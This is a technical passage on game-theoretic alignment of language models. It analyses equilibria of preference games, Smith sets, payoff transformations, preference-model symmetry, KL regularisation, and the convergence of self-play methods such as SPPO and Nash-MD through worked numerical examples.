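Such a balance never occurs when the number of people is odd and each has a strict ranking. Every margin, counted in votes, is then an odd whole number. According to Brandl, a 1997 proof by Laffond and others shows that a symmetric zero-sum game with odd whole-number payoffs has a unique equilibrium, generalising Fisher and Ryan's 1992 result for payoffs of 1 and −1.

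A parity argument shows that there is only one equilibrium. If there were two, every response in their combined support would break even against both, so the equations on that set would have two independent solutions. But a table of even size with zeros on the diagonal and odd numbers everywhere else has an odd, and therefore nonzero, determinant, so its equations have no solution except zero. Removing one row and the matching column from a table of odd size leaves a table of even size, so the equations for the odd-sized table have at most one independent solution.

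The results on uniqueness and odd support together imply that with an odd number of raters and an even number of responses, at least one response must get zero probability, whatever the votes are. This limits a claim by Liu and colleagues. They point out that if a random process decides each contest, the probability that a single cycle runs through all the responses approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. They conjecture that the same happens when a fixed number of people rank the responses at random. The Smith set would then contain every response, and "all responses could possibly be included" in the equilibrium, which they take as evidence of a potential to preserve preferences for every response.

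When the number of responses is odd, all of them can have positive probability. Suppose n is odd and n equal-sized groups of people rank n responses. The first group ranks them y1 ≻ y2 ≻ … ≻ yn, and each later group moves the first response in the previous group's ranking to the end. Each response's margins over its rivals sum to zero, so giving every response probability 1/n is an equilibrium, and by the parity argument it is the only one. The three-group example is the case n = 3.

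Such symmetry is rare in a random game. Brandl's main theorem applies when the margins are independent, continuous random numbers that are as likely to be negative as positive. Under these conditions, every set with an odd number of responses is equally likely to be the support, with probability 1/2^(n−1), where n is the total number of responses.

To see why, take n odd and ask when all n responses get positive probability. The break-even equations have one solution, up to scaling, and it is an equilibrium only if all its entries have the same sign. Reversing every contest between some chosen responses and the rest gives an equally likely game and flips the signs of the chosen responses' entries in the solution. All sign patterns are therefore equally likely. Flipping every sign gives the same solution, so there are 2^(n−1) distinct patterns. Only one has all signs equal, so the probability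 is 1/2^(n−1). For a smaller support of k responses, the signs must agree within the support, which has probability 1/2^(k−1), and each of the n − k responses outside it must lose to the mixture, which has probability 1/2 for each. The product is again 1/2^(n−1).

| Number of responses | Chance that one gets everything | Chance that all get something | Average number with positive probability |
|---|---|---|---|
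| 3 | 75% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 31% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 3.5% | 0.4% | 4.5 |
| 21 | 0.002% | 0.0001% | 10.5 |

On average, half the responses get positive probability, and the chance that all of them do shrinks towards zero as the set grows. Brandl's theorem also covers games in which every margin has the same size and a coin flip decides which response wins each comparison, a case Fisher and Reeves solved in 1995. Liu and colleagues' remark is based on this kind of random contest. When there are many responses in that model, the Smith set almost certainly contains all of them, and the equilibrium almost certainly gives about half of them zero probability.

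The pattern also appears in games where the two players have different options. Brandl cites a 2004 proof by Jonasson that about half the actions keep positive probability in large random zero-sum games of this kind. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) likewise reports that a substantial fraction of the optimal probabilities in such games are exactly zero.

Votes by people with consistent rankings do not satisfy Brandl's condition, so one shouldn't expect exactly half the responses to keep positive probability in a real vote. His theorem implies that three responses form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the calculation in Liu and colleagues' proof gives a cycle only one time in 18 when three people rank three responses at random. The results of random contests also don't depend on the quality of the responses. Most of the texts a model could produce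 in reply to a prompt are nonsense that nearly everyone would rank below any sensible answer. Those texts are outside the Smith set, so only sensible answers can get positive probability.

### Paraphrases and near-copies

Counting responses can also overstate the variety of answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that when developers sample candidate responses from a model, the samples tend to cluster around a few answers, each appearing in many versions that differ in phrasing, order or length. The number of versions of an answer in the data depends on how the developers sampled and filtered the candidates, as well as on what people prefer.

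In the unregularised game, replacing a response with several copies does not change the probabilities of the other responses. A group of responses are copies of one another if each response outside the group gets the same vote share against all of them, whether or not they tie with each other. If copies replace y1, they divide its old probability in the proportions they would get in a game among themselves. This property is called composition consistency, and Brandl, Brandt and Seedig used it to derive maximal lotteries.

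The new policy does exactly as well as the old one against any response outside the group, because every copy does as well against that response as y1 did. Against a copy, the part of the policy outside the group does as well as it did against y1, and the part inside the group at least breaks even because it is an equilibrium of the contest among the copies. So no response beats the new policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this property as one way maximal lotteries offer some protection against irrelevant alternatives.

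In the 45/35/20 example, the game's output was (0.60, 0.10, 0.30). If y1 comes in three wordings that form a cycle with equal margins, the model gives each wording with probability 0.20 and the other two responses with probabilities 0.10 and 0.30. The support grows from three responses to five, but the total probability of each answer is unchanged.

Reward-based fine-tuning lacks this protection. In the same example, the fully optimised reward-tuned model outputs y2 only while y3 makes up more than 30 percent of the candidates. With uniform sampling, adding a close paraphrase of y2 lowers y3's share from a third to a quarter. y1 then gets the top score, and the model outputs it instead of either wording of y2.

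Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many similar responses around them. Under some smoothness conditions, adding a near-copy of a response then has little effect on the scores. The weights depend on how the developers measure the distance between two responses, so they still have to decide which responses count as similar.

Composition consistency keeps duplicates from inflating an answer's probability, but it doesn't make a mixed policy diverse in content. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B in any wording, and the candidates include three wordings of A that form a cycle. No response is a Condorcet winner, because each wording of A loses to another wording. The equilibrium is therefore mixed, as the theorem of Liu and colleagues predicts, and by their criterion the policy preserves minority preferences.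 But the Smith set contains only the three wordings of A, so the model never gives answer B.

With more wordings, the support can be much larger while the content stays just as uniform. If A had 21 wordings and the margins between them were as random as in Brandl's theorem, about half of the wordings would get positive probability on average. So we can't tell from the number of responses in the support whether they express different views or paraphrase the same one.

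Real paraphrases are rarely exact copies, since a change of wording usually shifts a few votes. Halpern and colleagues state that approximate copies can change a maximal lottery even when they are arbitrarily close to exact. The change may only affect how an answer's probability is split among its wordings, and the total for each answer is usually more stable. Suppose every paraphrase's vote share against the other answers is within ε of the original's. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's paraphrases then gives a policy over the original responses that wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons with any of them, however many paraphrases there are. If the original equilibrium was unique, these totals must therefore be close to the original probabilities once ε is small enough.

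How small ε must be depends on the population, and it may have to be tiny near a tie. Suppose 49.9 percent of the population is in group 1, so that y3 narrowly beats y1 and the output is (0.599, 0.002, 0.399). Now add a paraphrase of y1 that wins 50.1 percent against y3 instead of 49.9, does as well as y1 against y2, and narrowly beats y1 itself. The paraphrase is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. The answer it shares with y1 rises from about 60 percent of the output to 100 percent, and y3 drops to zero, although the two wordings' win rates against y3 differ by only 0.2 percentage points. However close a paraphrase is required to be, some population is near enough to a tie for this to happen.

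Whether two wordings of an answer count as copies depends on people's votes, not on whether they mean the same thing, and those votes can differ substantially. In the 45/35/20 example, y1 gets 45 percent of the vote against y3. If raters like detail, a longer version of y1 might get 51 percent. If it also beat y2 and the shorter version, it would be a Condorcet winner, and y2 and y3 would disappear from the output even though no one had changed their opinion of the answers themselves.

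## How the payoff function changes the output

So far, each player's payoff has been the share of people who prefer its response. Munos and colleagues chose this deliberately, and they list using preferences directly, without a fitted reward or a non-linear transformation, among the main differences from earlier methods. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) see no reason why the payoff has to be the raw share. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, they work out which other payoffs keep the properties described above.

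In their version, the first player receives Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) and the second player loses the same amount, where Ψ is any function that turns a vote share into a number. Ψ(t) = t gives the plain game. Adding a constant to Ψ or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the equilibria. Another natural choice is the log-odds, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1−t)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of y against y' equals r(y) − r(y'), so the first player does best by maximising the reward r whatever the opponent does, and the game reduces to reward-based fine-tuning.

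For most choices of Ψ the game is no longer symmetric, and the two players can have different equilibrium policies. Shi and colleagues treat the first player's policy as the model's output. They assume throughout that no two responses tie.

### The exact conditions

A useful baseline is Ψ(1/2), the payoff from an even split. Relative to it, winning with a share t of the vote raises the payoff by Ψ(t) − Ψ(1/2), and losing to a response that gets a share t lowers the payoff by Ψ(1/2) − Ψ(1−t). Shi and colleagues prove three theorems, each giving a necessary and sufficient condition.

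| Guarantee | Condition on Ψ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| The output is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 | Every loss costs something and no win does |
| In addition, the output is mixed whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 | A win gains at least as much as the matching loss costs |
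| The output stays inside the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 | A win gains exactly what the matching loss costs |

The second and third theorems also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2, but only the proofs of necessity use this assumption. A payoff that meets either theorem's condition therefore has that theorem's guarantee even if it is discontinuous at 1/2.

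The first condition is weak because it doesn't require Ψ to be increasing, so a 60 percent win could have a higher payoff than a 90 percent win. It is still enough to make always giving the Condorcet winner, y*, the only equilibrium policy. The first player can secure at least Ψ(1/2) by always giving y*. If its policy ever gives anything else, an opponent who always gives y* keeps the first player's expected payoff below Ψ(1/2), because every other response loses to y*.

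Under the second condition, the first player can get at least Ψ(1/2) by copying the opponent's policy. When both players draw from the same policy, each pair of responses comes up equally often in either order, and the gain in one order at least offsets the loss in the other. The value of the game is therefore at least Ψ(1/2). A policy that always gives the same response can't guarantee that much unless the response is a Condorcet winner, because otherwise an opponent can play a response that beats it.

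With equality, the second player can also copy the first, so the value is Ψ(1/2) and the game is symmetric again. The earlier proof that the plain game stays inside the Smith set then applies here too. If a policy sometimes gave responses from outside the set, an opponent could keep its payoff below Ψ(1/2) by copying it and redrawing those responses from inside the set.

### A payoff that selects the response everyone else beats

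The logarithm of the vote share, Ψ(t) = log t, is increasing, so it meets the first condition and selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. But a loss lowers the payoff more than an equally large win raises it. Relative to a tie, an 80–20 win raises the payoff by 0.470 and an 80–20 loss lowers it by 0.916.

Shi and colleagues prove that their second condition is necessary by means of a game with four responses, and the logarithm makes a concrete case of it. Let y1 beat y2, y2 beat y3 and y3 beat y1, each with 80 percent of the vote, and let all three beat y4 by 55 to 45. The first player's payoffs are:

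| Payoff to the row | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Average over y1, y2, y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | −0.693 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.598 | −0.842 |
| y2 | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.223 | −0.598 | −0.842 |
| y3 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.598 | −0.842 |
| y4 | −0.799 | −0.799 | −0.799 | −0.693 | −0.799 |

Suppose the opponent plays y1, y2 and y3 with probability 1/3 each. The last column gives the first player's payoff for each reply against this mix, and y4 has the highest. If the first player always gives y4, its payoff is −0.799 against any of the other three replies and −0.693 against y4, so the opponent can't lower it by switching. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The first player has no other equilibrium policy, because putting any probability on y1, y2 or y3 would lower its average payoff against this opponent below −0.799. The model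 therefore always gives y4, even though y4 loses the vote against each of the other replies.

y4 succeeds here because it never loses badly. Each response in the cycle has one heavy defeat, and under this payoff its one large win doesn't make up for it.

No population of people with consistent rankings could produce those 80 percent majorities. Each person can agree with at most two of the three contests in a cycle, so the three winning shares add up to at most 200 percent. But the failure also occurs with smaller majorities, such as when three equal groups have rankings that produce a two-to-one cycle, and 49 percent of each group put y4 first while 51 percent put it last. Each response in the cycle then averages −0.732 against an even mixture of the three, while y4 gets log 0.49 = −0.713. The output is again y4 alone, whereas the plain game gives y4 no probability.

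Payoffs that reward wins more than they punish losses fail in a different way. Ψ(t) = t² meets the second condition, so the equilibrium policy never settles on a single response without a Condorcet winner, but it can include responses from outside the Smith set. Suppose there are two cycles of three responses, both with two-to-one majorities, and every response in the first cycle beats every response in the second by 51 to 49. The Smith set is the first cycle, but the equilibrium policy gives the second cycle about 23 percent of the probability. A response's average payoff is 0.269 against its own cycle, while a response from the first cycle gets only 0.260 against the second. If the first player always chose from the first cycle, the opponent could lower that player's payoff by choosing from the second, so the first player sometimes chooses from the second cycle too.

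Both failures depend on a response that loses very narrowly. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, a narrow enough loss has almost the same payoff as a tie, so any imbalance between the payoffs for wins and losses leads to a failure in some population. A payoff with a jump at 1/2 can avoid this. Shi and colleagues show that if all wins have one fixed payoff and all losses another, the output stays in the Smith set even when the two payoffs don't balance, for example +1 for a win, −5 for a loss and 0 when a response meets itself. A 51–49 loss then has the same payoff as a landslide loss.

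### Same Smith set, different probabilities

The third condition doesn't determine the probabilities. For a cycle of three, the formula (b, c, a)/(a + b + c) still applies when a, b and c are the gains from the three wins rather than the margins. In the 45/35/20 population, the winning shares around the cycle are 65, 80 and 55 percent.

| Payoff | Gains from the three wins | Output (y1, y2, y3) |
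|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.15, 0.30, 0.05 | (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) |
| Log-odds | 0.62, 1.39, 0.20 | (0.63, 0.09, 0.28) |
| Win or lose | 1, 1, 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| Cube of the margin | 0.027, 0.216, 0.001 | (0.885, 0.004, 0.111) |

Log-odds and vote shares give similar results because log-odds are almost proportional to the margin unless the majority is large. As long as a larger majority never gets a lower payoff than a smaller one, y1 is at least as likely as y3, and y3 at least as likely as y2. Within that order, a steep enough payoff can bring the probability of y1 as close to 1 as one likes, while the win-or-lose payoff makes all three equally likely.

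In larger sets, payoffs can also disagree about which responses appear. The finely balanced population of four responses in the previous section is an example. When y1 beats y2 with 53.1 percent, the plain payoff gives (0.375, 0, 0.5, 0.125). A win-or-lose payoff gives (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3), since y1 beats y2, y2 beats y4 and y4 beats y1, while y3 beats only y4. Half of the model's answers are y3 under one payoff and none are under the other, although both payoffs meet all three conditions. (Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff can make the output match a given target distribution in general, which is a stricter demand.)

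### Margins or wins

The choice between margins and wins already separated Fishburn's lotteries from Kreweras's. Margins have a practical advantage: developers can use them without knowing any vote shares. If one randomly chosen person judges each duel and the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, the average payoff is the margin. Whatever values a developer assigns to single judgments, the average is a linear function of the vote share. A nonlinear payoff, such as +1 for the side with the majority, requires an estimate of the vote share first.

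The consistency requirements of Brandl, Brandt and Seedig are also a reason to use margins. Every payoff that meets the third condition handles exact copies correctly, by the same argument as for the plain payoff, but these payoffs differ on the requirement for merged electorates. Suppose one electorate has the majorities of 65, 80 and 55 percent above. In a second electorate of equal size, the cycle runs the other way, with 60 percent for the winner of each contest. If only wins count, each electorate alone chooses the three responses with equal probability. After a merger, y1 beats both y2 and y3 with 52.5 percent, so the combined electorate chooses y1 every time, although neither half did. Margins prevent this because the merged margins are averages of the original ones, so a lottery that at least breaks even against every response in both electorates also does so in the merged electorate.

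The best reason to count only wins is that the percentages may be unreliable. Some pairs may be harder to judge than others, so raters may guess more often on them. If half the raters guessed when comparing y2 with y3, the 80 percent majority would fall to 65 percent. The plain output would then change from (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) to about (0.43, 0.14, 0.43), while the win-or-lose output would stay the same. Raters who guess on every pair don't change the plain output, because they shrink all the margins by the same factor.

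The drawback of the win-or-lose payoff is that the output jumps further at a tie. In the earlier near-tie example, the plain output changes 40 percent of the model's answers. The win-or-lose output changes two thirds of them, because it goes from giving each response a third of the time to always giving y1. Log-odds have a different drawback, since they are infinite when a vote is unanimous. With ten raters per pair, a 10–0 result would be common for clearly unequal responses, so developers would have to cap or smooth the estimate.

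For a model trained on a few noisy judgments per pair, the margin seems the safer default. It needs the fewest assumptions about the vote shares, and a small error in them usually does less damage than under a rule that depends only on which response wins the majority.

### When a preference model scores the two orders inconsistently

Developers can't ask the whole population about every pair of responses, so they train a second neural network, the preference model, to estimate P(y ≻ y') and use its estimates as payoffs. Shi and colleagues therefore interpret their theorems as statements about estimation error, with Ψ representing the distortion that the network introduces. If the network gives 1/2 when a response is compared with itself and correctly identifies which response the majority prefers in every other pair, the output is still the Condorcet winner when there is one, however inaccurate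 the percentages are. The proof uses only which side of 1/2 each estimate falls on, so the errors can also differ from pair to pair.

Staying inside the Smith set also requires the estimate for y against y' and the estimate for y' against y to add up to 1. Many preference models read both responses in sequence as one input, and nothing in such a network forces the estimates from the two orders to meet this condition. If they don't, the model acts as an asymmetric payoff.

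If the network multiplies the odds of whichever response comes first by 1.5, it scores an even contest as 60 percent. Suppose the two-to-one cycle also has a fourth response, y4, that loses to each of the others by 50.5 to 49.5. With the bias, two-to-one wins score 0.75, two-to-one losses 0.429 and self-comparisons 0.60. Against an even mixture of the three responses in the cycle, each of those three therefore averages 0.593, while y4 scores 0.595. As with the logarithm, the first player's equilibrium policy is y4 alone.

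This is the policy of a player whose opponent tries to lower its score. Developers often train one policy against copies of itself instead, with its own response always in the first position. This training can settle only on a policy that is a best reply to itself, which in a symmetric game is the same as an equilibrium policy. In this example, the self-play policy gives about a third of the probability, rather than all of it, to y4, which is outside the Smith set.

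Correcting only the self-comparisons can make the output worse. If the network adds five percentage points to the first response in every comparison, including those between identical responses, the bias is constant and doesn't change the equilibrium. But if y1 beats y2 by 52 to 48 and the developers reset only the self-comparisons to 1/2, the network scores y1 against y2 at 0.57 and y2 against y1 at 0.53. The first player's equilibrium policy then outputs y1, the Condorcet winner, only 30 percent of the time.

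A simple fix is to run the network in both orders and average its estimate for y in the first position with 1 minus its estimate for y' in the first position. This guarantees a symmetric result but doubles the computation. In the last example, it gives the correct 52 percent.

### Which models enforce the symmetry

Munos and colleagues assume in their theory that a pair's preference probabilities in the two orders add up to 1, but the preference model in their experiments doesn't enforce this. They prompt a language model with a text and two numbered summaries, ask which is better, and pass one of its output values through a logistic function. Showing the training pairs in random order would push such a model towards symmetry but couldn't guarantee it. At its best, the preference model agreed with human ratings on test data about 78 percent of the time, against 76 percent for a reward model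 of the same size. Shi and colleagues list this preference model among several in use that don't guarantee symmetry, along with PairRM, a 2023 model by Jiang and others that also reads both responses together.

| Type of preference model | Symmetric by construction | Can represent a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | Yes | No |
| Network that reads both responses together | No | Yes |
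| General preference model | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid of ranking and cyclic parts | Yes | Yes |

The general preference model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), represents each response as a vector with an even number of coordinates. In two dimensions, the score of (u1, u2) against (w1, w2) is u1·w2 − u2·w1, and a logistic function converts this score into a probability. In higher dimensions, the model sums such terms. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, so the two probabilities add to 1 and a response gets 1/2 against itself. If every two-dimensional vector has 1 as its second coordinate, the score of (r, 1) against (r', 1) is r − r', and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle in which each response is preferred to the next.

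A symmetric model can still get majorities wrong. In a two-dimensional model, one response beats another when the second lies less than half a turn ahead of it around a circle. No half-circle can contain all three members of a three-way cycle, so the model can't represent a fourth response that beats them all, even if that response is the Condorcet winner. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that four dimensions are enough for some such cases, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle the model can't represent together with a response that beats all its members.

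The hybrid model adds an ordinary reward to the vectors. The score of y against y' is r(y) − r(y') plus a term like the one in the general preference model. Both parts change sign when the responses swap places, so the whole score does too, as required. The design is based on an earlier result by Balduzzi and others that any such score splits in exactly one way into a ranking part and a cyclic part that averages to zero over all opponents.

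For the 45/35/20 population, the log-odds preferences split into a ranking part and a cyclic part. The ranking part of each response is its average score against all three responses, itself included, which is 0.14 for y1, 0.26 for y2 and −0.40 for y3. In the cyclic part, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each by 0.74. The ranking part alone would put y2 first, as the fitted reward did. Adding the cyclic part back makes y2 the least likely response in the game's output.

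Huang and colleagues argue that a large enough reward can always lift a Condorcet winner above a cycle, because the cyclic part is bounded. But they clip the reward to a fixed range, so this works only if the range is wide enough. They tested this on artificial preferences over four responses per prompt, with a cycle of three below one dominant response. Accuracy rose from about 50 to 75 percent, levelled off, and then rose towards 100. The plateau is consistent with a model that knows only the dominant response, which would get three of the six pairs right and guess the rest. The hybrid reached the plateau sooner than a four-dimensional general preference model and ended with higher accuracy, while a two-dimensional one failed to learn the cycle. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the hybrid's best average was only about one percentage point above the best alternative.

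The two parts also don't separate cleanly in a trained model. The second part is purely cyclic only if the response vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51) for vectors of length 1 in one trained model, which suggests that the cyclic part included some of the ranking. This makes the parts harder to interpret, but the score remains symmetric, so the equilibrium stays inside the Smith set of the model's own majorities. Whether those match people's majorities depends on how well the model has learned them.

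## What training and regularisation do to the mixture

The equilibria described so far are for a game in which a player can choose any policy without penalty. In practice, developers penalise a policy for departing from the reference policy, and the training run they use to find the equilibrium may not reach it. The penalty and the training algorithm both affect how often the model gives each response.

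### The regularised equilibrium

Munos and colleagues charge both players for departing from the reference policy π_ref. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π, π_ref) + τ·KL(π', π_ref),

where KL(π, π_ref) is the sum of π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over all responses and τ is the strength of the penalty. Each player pays for its own departure and gains from the opponent's, so the game is still symmetric and its value is still 1/2.

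To find the best reply to a fixed opponent π', consider the marginal value of giving response y a little more probability, which is P(y ≻ π') − τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ. At the best reply this must be equal for all responses, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would raise the payoff. So π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ). In equilibrium both players use the same policy, which gives

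π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

The policy appears on both sides, so the equation has to be solved for it. Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one solution. To see why there can't be two, suppose π and ρ both satisfy it. If we take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π(y) − ρ(y) and sum over all responses, the left side becomes KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π). The right side is zero, because P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1 and the differences π(y) − ρ(y) add up to zero. Both divergences are therefore zero, so the two policies are the same.

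When τ is large, the exponential hardly varies between responses, so the output stays close to the reference policy; as τ shrinks, the output approaches an equilibrium of the unregularised game. The regularised equilibrium scores at least 1/2 after penalties, so before penalties it wins at least 1/2 − τ·log(1/π_ref(y)) of its comparisons with any response y. Vojnović (2026) states this bound in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* for the response the reference policy gives least often. The bound is weak for whole texts. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of about 37 percent, log(1/π_ref(y)) is about 100, and the bound guarantees nothing unless τ is below about 0.005.

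If the unregularised game has several equilibria, then as τ shrinks the output approaches the one that diverges least from the reference policy. In the 50/30/20 population, where y1 and y3 tie, every mixture from (0.6, 0, 0.4) to (1, 0, 0) is an equilibrium. The output approaches (0.6, 0, 0.4) if the reference policy is uniform, and about (0.89, 0, 0.11) if it is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

### How much of the mixture comes from the reference policy

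When y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each by two to one, the output without regularisation gives each response a probability of one third. If a model trained with τ = 0.1 instead gives the three responses probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), we can solve for the reference policy that produces this output.

Against this mixture, y1 wins 51.7 percent of comparisons, y2 wins 45 percent and y3 wins 53.3 percent. Dividing each output probability by exp(P(y ≻ π*)/0.1) and rescaling gives a reference policy of (0.399, 0.466, 0.135). The same reference policy gives different outputs at other penalties.

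| Penalty τ | Output (y1, y2, y3) | Win rate of the best single response against it |
|---|---|---|
| No training | (0.399, 0.466, 0.135) | 55.5% |
| 1 | (0.420, 0.445, 0.135) | 55.2% |
| 0.1 | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | 53.3% |
| 0.01 | (0.359, 0.314, 0.327) | 50.8% |
| 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 50.0% |

The three responses have interchangeable roles in the votes, so the votes don't explain why y1 appears more often than y3. With a uniform reference policy, each response would have probability one third at every τ. The inequality therefore comes entirely from the reference policy, and the penalty determines how much of it remains and in what form. At τ = 0.1, y1 has a higher probability than in either the reference policy or the unregularised equilibrium, so the output doesn't move directly from one to the other as τ changes.

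Regularisation also produces mixtures when there is no cycle. Suppose there are only two responses and 60 percent of people prefer y1. Whatever the opponent does, y1's win rate is 10 percentage points above y2's, so at τ = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of y1 by exp(1), or about 2.7. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, the trained model gives y1 73 percent of the time. If the reference policy gives y1 only 1 percent of the time, the trained model gives it 2.7 percent of the time, although y1 is the Condorcet winner. A regularised model gives some probability to everything the reference policy can produce, so the theorem that an output is mixed only when there is no Condorcet winner doesn't apply to it.

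Reward-based fine-tuning with the same kind of penalty also produces a mixed output, proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ). For the two-to-one cycle, the fitted scores are equal if the developers sample pairs uniformly, so the reward-tuned model reproduces the reference policy. Its output of (0.399, 0.466, 0.135) is about as spread out as the game's (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). A developer therefore can't attribute varied answers in a game-trained model to the game without knowing how varied the reference policy's answers already were.

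Regularisation removes the jumps described earlier. An argument like the one for uniqueness shows that if no vote share changes by more than δ, at most a fraction δ/(2τ) of the model's answers changes. When group 1 grew from 49.9 to 50.1 percent of the population, 40 percent of the unregularised model's answers changed. With τ = 0.1, at most 1 percent would change. Regularisation therefore makes the output more stable against small errors in the vote shares, but it also gives the reference policy more influence.

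### Why plain self-play goes round in circles

The simplest way to train on the game is to improve the model against its current self. Each round sets

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)),

where η is the step size. Game theorists call this rule multiplicative weights. A response that wins more than half its comparisons with the current policy becomes more likely relative to one that wins less than half.

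If the policy for the two-to-one cycle starts at (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), y1 and y3 win more than half their comparisons, so both grow while y2 shrinks. As y2 becomes rarer and y3 more common, y1 wins less often, because it beats y2 but loses to y3. Soon y1 is shrinking and y3 is the most common response. That favours y2, which beats y3, and the growth of y2 then favours y1. The policy returns to roughly where it started, and the process repeats.

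To see whether the loops get tighter, we can track the divergence KL(π*, π_t) between the equilibrium and the current policy. When the equilibrium gives every response positive probability, it wins exactly half its comparisons with any policy. Using this in the update rule shows that each round changes the divergence by

log of the average of exp(η·(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)), with y drawn from π_t.

The exponent averages to zero because a policy wins half the time against itself. The exponential function curves upwards, so its average is more than 1 unless every response wins exactly half the time. The divergence therefore grows in every round, and with ordinary step sizes the policy spirals outwards. If the steps are extremely small, the growth is negligible and the policy follows a closed loop. Near the equilibrium of the two-to-one cycle, a step size of 1 increases the distance by about 0.46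 percent per round, or tenfold in 500 rounds.

As the spiral widens, the policy spends long periods giving nearly the same response every time. A developer who stops the run and releases the last model gets whichever response was dominant at that point. Vojnović proves that if there is a Condorcet winner, the policy that always gives that response attracts nearby policies. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, every policy that always gives a single response repels nearby policies.

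The average of the policies over time behaves much better. A response that kept beating the current policy would keep gaining probability, which it can't do forever because a probability can't exceed 1. After T rounds, the share of comparisons that a response y has won, averaged over the rounds, is therefore at most

1/2 + log(1/π_0(y))/(ηT) + η/8,

where π_0 is the starting policy. The payoff is linear in the opponent's policy, so this is also a limit on how often y beats the averaged policy. With three responses, a uniform start, a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, no response beats the average more than about 52.3 percent of the time. For a text with log(1/π_0(y)) = 100, the best fixed step size needs 20,000 rounds to bring this bound down to 55 percent.

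Using the averaged policy would mean choosing a past version of the model at random for each answer. Developers would have to keep every version available, and each version of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Averaging the parameters wouldn't give the same result, because a network's output probabilities are not a linear function of its parameters. Nash-EMA, an algorithm from Munos and colleagues, uses a moving average of parameters, but this only approximates a mixture of past policies.

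### Which equilibrium the last model approaches

Because developers release one model, most later work has looked for methods whose last policy converges. The methods differ in which equilibrium they approach.

| Method | What the last policy approaches | Conditions in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play, including SPPO | Nothing in general when there is a cycle | Only the time average converges |
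| Self-play with a fixed reference | Regularised equilibrium | Exact updates and small steps |
| Nash-MD | Regularised equilibrium | Exact updates and shrinking steps |
| Extragradient and optimistic updates | Unregularised equilibrium | Exact updates and small steps |
| Repeated re-centring | Unregularised equilibrium | An equilibrium that gives positive probability to everything the initial policy can produce |

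"Exact updates" means that the policy can assign each response its own probability and that the vote shares are known. A neural network fitted to samples meets neither condition.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which Wu and others proposed in 2024, is a practical version of the plain update. It samples several responses, estimates how often each one beats the current policy, and trains the network so that the change in a response's log-probability matches η times the amount by which its win rate exceeds one half. Swamy and others had studied the same equilibrium shortly before, mainly for tasks with a sequence of decisions. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) point out in *COMAL* that methods of this family do not fix the circling problem, because they imitate the plain update.

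A fixed reference policy supplies a pull that can stop the spiral. The update becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ)·π_ref(y)^(ητ)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)).

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), a method by Zhang and others, follows this rule. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that under it the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ητ/2 per round if η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5). For τ = 0.1, the step size η can be at most about 0.2.

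Larger steps can bring the circling back. At the extreme, ητ = 1, each round computes the full best reply to the previous model, starting again from the original reference policy. Vojnović proves that this converges for any votes if τ is above 1/2. In the two-to-one cycle with a uniform reference policy, linearising the update shows that training started near the equilibrium still converges for τ down to about 0.096. Below that, the policy moves away from the equilibrium, so training can fail to find it even though it is unique.

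Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent to a blend of the current model and the reference policy, proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ)·π_ref(y)^(ητ), and starts each update from the same blend. With step sizes that shrink over time, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds. The bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds for τ = 0.1 and about 800,000 for τ = 0.01. A comparison table in *COMAL* lists Nash-MD as non-convergent, but the paper's text correctly describes it as converging in the regularised game.

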